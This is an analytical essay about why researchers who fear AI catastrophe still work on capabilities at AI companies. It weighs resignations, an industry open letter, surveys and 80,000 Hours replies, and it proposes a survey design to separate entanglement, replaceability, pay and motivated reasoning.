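Thomas accepts the danger and thinks his work reduces it. He didn't say he would resign if he changed his mind, but he would no longer have the reason he gave for taking part. Even a 25% chance that he is wrong would make the job bad in expectation if the harm from being wrong were more than three times the benefit from being right. Someone in his position therefore needs to estimate how bad the mistake would be as well as how likely it is.

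Thomas's view of other companies doesn't fit Josh H's explanation so well. If capabilities research were good mainly because safety researchers need better models, a new training method would help them whichever company discovered it. But Thomas thinks the same kind of work is good at Anthropic and bad at other companies, so his opinion must depend heavily on who does it. Safety researchers' need for better models could still be part of his reasoning, because a company that lets them use its best models gets more safety out of each advance. But someone could probably change his mind faster by showing that Anthropic is no more careful than its rivals than by showing that safety research can manage with existing models.

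Thomas also thought most of his colleagues in the industry were somewhere between deeply principled people and people of ordinary character who tell themselves a vague story about doing good. Someone's decision to work at an AI company is unlikely to depend on a vague story, since they could easily replace it with another.

Some industry leaders give almost the same reason as Josh H. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic deny any inherent conflict between safety and capability. They say more powerful models usually follow their users' intentions better, and they hope such models will work out how to make later ones safe. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had made this last argument in a blog post days earlier.

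But Pachocki also wrote that racing towards self-improving AI was risky, and he favoured voluntary steps and binding rules to slow companies down. He evidently thinks that safety needs more capable AI and that companies may be building it too fast. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, so their executives had a strong reason to say that capability and safety go together whether or not they believed it.

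Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, said that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, as Nolan reported. The Washington Times (2026) quoted him as saying that many staff at AI developers "desperately want to slow down" to learn how to build AI more safely. This suggests that many of them don't consider capabilities research harmless, though Marks was describing other people's motives.

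Carlsmith is a clearer exception to Josh H's account. He says that Anthropic's overall effect on the world is "not a decisive crux" for whether he should work there, so he could change his mind about the company and still stay.

### Capabilities staff who want to slow down

Some people who make AI more capable say openly that the industry may need to slow down. Seventy of them and their colleagues added comments to the open letter of July 2026, according to a copy saved on the day of its release (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*). By then 1,134 people had signed the letter, 867 of them by name.

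Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that AI models were doing more of his team's work every month. He thought a rapid acceleration might be dangerous for society, so having a way to slow down would be prudent. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, felt "quite afraid" of every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Swante Scholz, a Google employee, worried that the company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely.

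These comments show that Josh H's claim is ambiguous. A person can believe that capabilities research does harm at its present pace without believing that their own job does harm. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote in the same collection, "We can't do this unless everyone does." Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus in the industry that no company could risk slowing down alone. Someone who thinks this way can agree with the critics about the research and still see no point in resigning.

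Josh H wrote about whether capabilities research is bad, but a decision to leave depends more directly on whether taking part in it is bad. His claim looks much stronger if we read it as a claim about taking part. Thomas then fits it well, and Clyde and Scholz may too, although neither explained why they stay. On this reading, however, entanglement is only one of several beliefs that could make the job seem acceptable.

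The letter doesn't show how common any of these beliefs are. It didn't call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted. One signer at Anthropic, Jeremy Hadfield, didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Another signer, at OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead. Nobody asked the signers whether their own work did harm, and people who disliked the letter didn't sign. Anthropic accounted for 533 of the early signatures, OpenAI for 330, Google for 191 and Meta for 62, but we can't infer much about opinion at each company from these numbers without knowing how many people received the letter.

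Jacob Coxon signed too, and resigned about six weeks later. His resignation fits Josh H's account if he left because he had come to see his work as harmful, but he may have thought so for some time before he acted. When he urged other researchers to reconsider, he expected them to make the excuse that "it's happening anyway", which is an argument about replaceability rather than entanglement.

### What safety researchers believe

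Josh H contrasted people at AI companies with safety researchers who think much safety work doesn't require advancing capabilities. A 2024 survey suggests that he overstated this contrast. For *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, AE Studio, a company that itself works on alignment, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. It asked them to rate statements on a five-point scale, first for their own opinion and then for what they thought their community believed.

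*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, by Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, reports that alignment researchers generally disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are "mutually exclusive goals". They also generally disagreed that people should not do alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities. But they expected their peers to see the two kinds of work as incompatible, so they, like Josh H, overestimated how strictly safety researchers separate them.

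They also preferred research topics that usually require trained models. They were most enthusiastic about testing models and about *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model, and least enthusiastic about theory.

More than 60% of the same respondents supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. If more than half also rejected the statement that the two goals are mutually exclusive, at least a tenth of the sample must have done both. This is a problem for a simple version of Josh H's argument, in which people who think the two kinds of research belong together approve of faster capabilities research.

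The statement about exclusive goals is also extreme. Someone could reject it just because they think a person or a field can pursue both, and still believe that every advance in capabilities does some harm. Berg and colleagues suspect that respondents weren't worried about advancing capabilities because others were already doing so too fast for alignment research to add much. That would make the side effects of safety research unimportant, but it wouldn't make capabilities research good for safety.

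AE Studio offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible respondent and recruited nearly all of them through posts on LessWrong, so the sample probably over-represents people who follow that forum's debates. Most respondents were under 30, and about 40% had spent at least two years in the field. Some worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, but AE Studio doesn't report their answers separately. So the survey can correct Josh H's picture of safety researchers, but it can't test his claim about the people who build more capable AI.

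### Eleven anonymous answers

The replies 80,000 Hours collected are more relevant to the question because they are about taking capabilities jobs. The charity deliberately asked people with varied views.

| Respondent | Does capabilities work do harm? | Should someone who fears AI take such a job? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not obviously | Often, early in a career |
| 2 | Some work that mixes safety and capabilities is probably good | Yes, for that kind of safety work |
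| 3 | Yes, with rare exceptions | No, as a rule |
| 4 | Unclear | Yes, to learn, with precautions |
| 5 | Yes, especially if published | Only where nobody pushes the frontier and research stays closed |
| 6 | On average, but it depends on the work | Not to work on the main obstacles to AGI without a clear safety benefit or careful safeguards |
| 7 | Presumably, unless there is a large benefit | Only for a large benefit of another kind |
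| 8 | One person adds very little | Yes, if there are other good reasons |
| 9 | Yes | Only after great care, and safety work is better |
| 10 | Yes, other things being equal | Often, because the benefits can easily be larger |
| 11 | It depends on the effect on trust between companies | At a leading company, only if it increases that trust |

Six of the eleven (3, 5, 6, 7, 9 and 10) start from the view that capabilities work does harm. None says that getting more capable AI sooner is generally good, but several would accept a worried person taking such a job, usually for the skills, the influence or the chance to improve relations between companies. Only 2 and 8 rely much on the idea that safety and capabilities research are hard to separate.

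Respondent 10 is the clearest counterexample to Josh H, because they think the research is harmful but would often recommend the job anyway. Respondent 9 strongly opposes such work but gives some of the best evidence for Josh H's view. They report that some organisations and individuals really do think faster progress is fine because more advanced models would allow better experiments on controlling AGI. They also report another common view, that the most safety-minded developers should reach AGI first. Critics have little reason to invent good motives for their opponents, so both views are probably real.

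80,000 Hours thought the replies probably represented the *range* of opinion among such people, which is plausible, although half of those invited didn't answer. One reply uses conference figures from 2021, so some of the opinions may be well out of date. The respondents were also advising other people, and people's advice can differ from their own reasons for taking a job.

### Lower estimates of the danger

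Many people who work on AI may think it is less dangerous than its critics do. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning or AI safety, who rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Their average answers differed by occupation.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
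| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field also asked when people should build AGI. Among industry respondents, 36% wanted it as fast as possible, compared with 23% of academics. Three quarters of the safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon".

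Only 18 respondents worked in industry and 10 in safety, so a few different answers would have changed these figures noticeably. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% responded. The industry group could include anyone who worked on machine learning at any company, so its members may not have resembled staff at Anthropic or OpenAI.

Field found that people who knew less about AI safety tended to worry less, and suggested that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. Of the participants, 63% had never heard of *instrumental convergence* or knew only its name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would still tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. But the correlation between knowing this idea and thinking people overstate the risk was weak (−0.23), so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. People who find the danger implausible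 may also be less inclined to read about it.

Even so, the survey shows that people who "believe in AI risk" can hold very different views. Overall, 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought people overstated those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% might sign a public warning, then work on capabilities because they think better medicine is worth that risk. That person would look like an example of Josh H's crux but would disagree with the critics about the size of the danger, or about how much risk the benefits justify.

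Not everyone who works at an AI company does so because they think the risk is low. Hubinger puts it above 10%, and Marks said that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Josh H's account is most useful for understanding people like these, if we also ask how they think their own work affects the risk.

### Pay, status and motivated reasoning

Chan said that METR and other nonprofits struggle to hire, in large part because of pay and a lack of social support, which is some evidence for his view that people join AI companies largely for money or status. According to a note in the second rebuttal, Pace and Chan disagreed about how often people give themselves selfish reasons for taking these jobs. Pace thought that many sincerely tell themselves it is good for a good person to build the dangerous machine, because a whole community of people who identify as altruists had moved into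 AI. Pace and Chan drew their sides in the debate, but this disagreement came out of a conversation between them, so it may reflect what they really thought.

Money and sincere belief can also motivate the same person. A large salary might attract someone to a job they would have refused if they thought it was harmful. Coxon's resignation shows that pay doesn't keep everyone, but we don't know how many people share his doubts and stay.

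Chan thought incentives would have a more troubling effect, making certain ideas, such as a pause in AI development, unthinkable inside the companies. Less than two years later, Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist all signed the July letter, as Fortune (2026) reported, so a coordinated slowdown was not unthinkable. But AI companies may find that idea easy to accept because it would slow their competitors too. Chan's worry would be more relevant to an idea that would hurt only the company itself, such as closing down alone.

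People are engaging in *motivated reasoning* when they reach a conclusion partly because they want it to be true. One respondent to 80,000 Hours had noticed that people at companies advancing capabilities tend to believe, or come to believe, that alignment will be fairly easy, and guessed that this was largely due to motivated reasoning and a wish to fit in. Carlsmith, who took precautions against this, thinks he worries substantially more about misaligned AI than is typical among Anthropic's leaders and staff. He published his views before he joined, so readers can at least check whether they change.

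Marks's remark that senior employees are more concerned seems to count against the idea that people grow complacent, but seniority isn't the same as time at the company, and some of Anthropic's leaders founded it because they were worried. A person can also stay afraid of AI while growing more certain that their employer is the solution. That belief would be especially convenient, because it makes the job seem more important as the danger grows.

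Departures can produce the same pattern even if nobody's opinion changes. Suppose 100 people who fear AI join a company, and 50 of them doubt that their work does good. If 30 of the doubters leave within two years, the share of the group who think their work does good rises from 50% to 71%. An outsider who interviewed the group at the start and again after two years might wrongly conclude that the company had changed people's minds.

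Motivated reasoning particularly complicates Josh H's argument, because it can produce exactly the beliefs he describes. A researcher may sincerely believe that capabilities research is necessary for safety and that they would leave if it weren't. But if they want to keep the job, they may never accept evidence that the research is unnecessary.

### How a study could separate these explanations

An outside organisation could test the explanations by anonymously surveying current and former staff at several frontier AI companies. It would record each person's type of work and ask how likely they think extinction or takeover is, how much that probability would change if the whole industry slowed by a year, and how much it would change if they resigned. The last two answers would distinguish people who think capabilities research is harmless from people who think it is harmful but would go on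 without them.

The researchers would then give each person one randomly chosen scenario and ask how likely they would be to leave within a year. A comparison group would answer the same question about their actual situation.

| Imagined change | Who should become more likely to leave |
|---|---|
| Safety research no longer needs more capable models | People who rely on entanglement |
| Their employer is no more careful than its rivals | People who rely on having a careful developer |
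| The company would be unable to replace them | People who rely on replaceability |
| A job outside AI offers the same pay and prestige | People who stay for money or status |
| The chance of catastrophe is 30% | People who think the danger is small |

Josh H's claim would be supported if capabilities staff who fear AI reacted strongly to the first scenario and much less to the others. A strong reaction to the second would suggest that most people reason as Thomas seems to. The researchers would need about 200 people for each version, or about 1,200 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting that a scenario doubled the share who would leave from 10% to 20%. That is a large sample, but more people signed the July letter. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* later put the number at roughly 1,400.

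To measure motivated reasoning, researchers would have to interview people when they receive a job offer and again two years later, including those who turn it down. Suppose both groups initially put the chance of catastrophe at 20% on average. If the estimate falls to 12% among those who accept and 17% among those who refuse, the job may account for about five of the eight points lost in the first group. This wouldn't be proof, because the two groups could differ in other ways. The researchers would also have to keep interviewing people who resign. Otherwise, if the most worried employees left, the average would fall even if nobody had changed their mind.

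Asking people whether they would give up a career is a poor way to find out if they would. Company decisions sometimes allow a better test. In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, employees who had joined because it was unusually careful had a new reason to leave. If researchers had asked staff beforehand why they had joined, they could have checked whether those employees resigned more often over the following year than colleagues who had joined for the pay.
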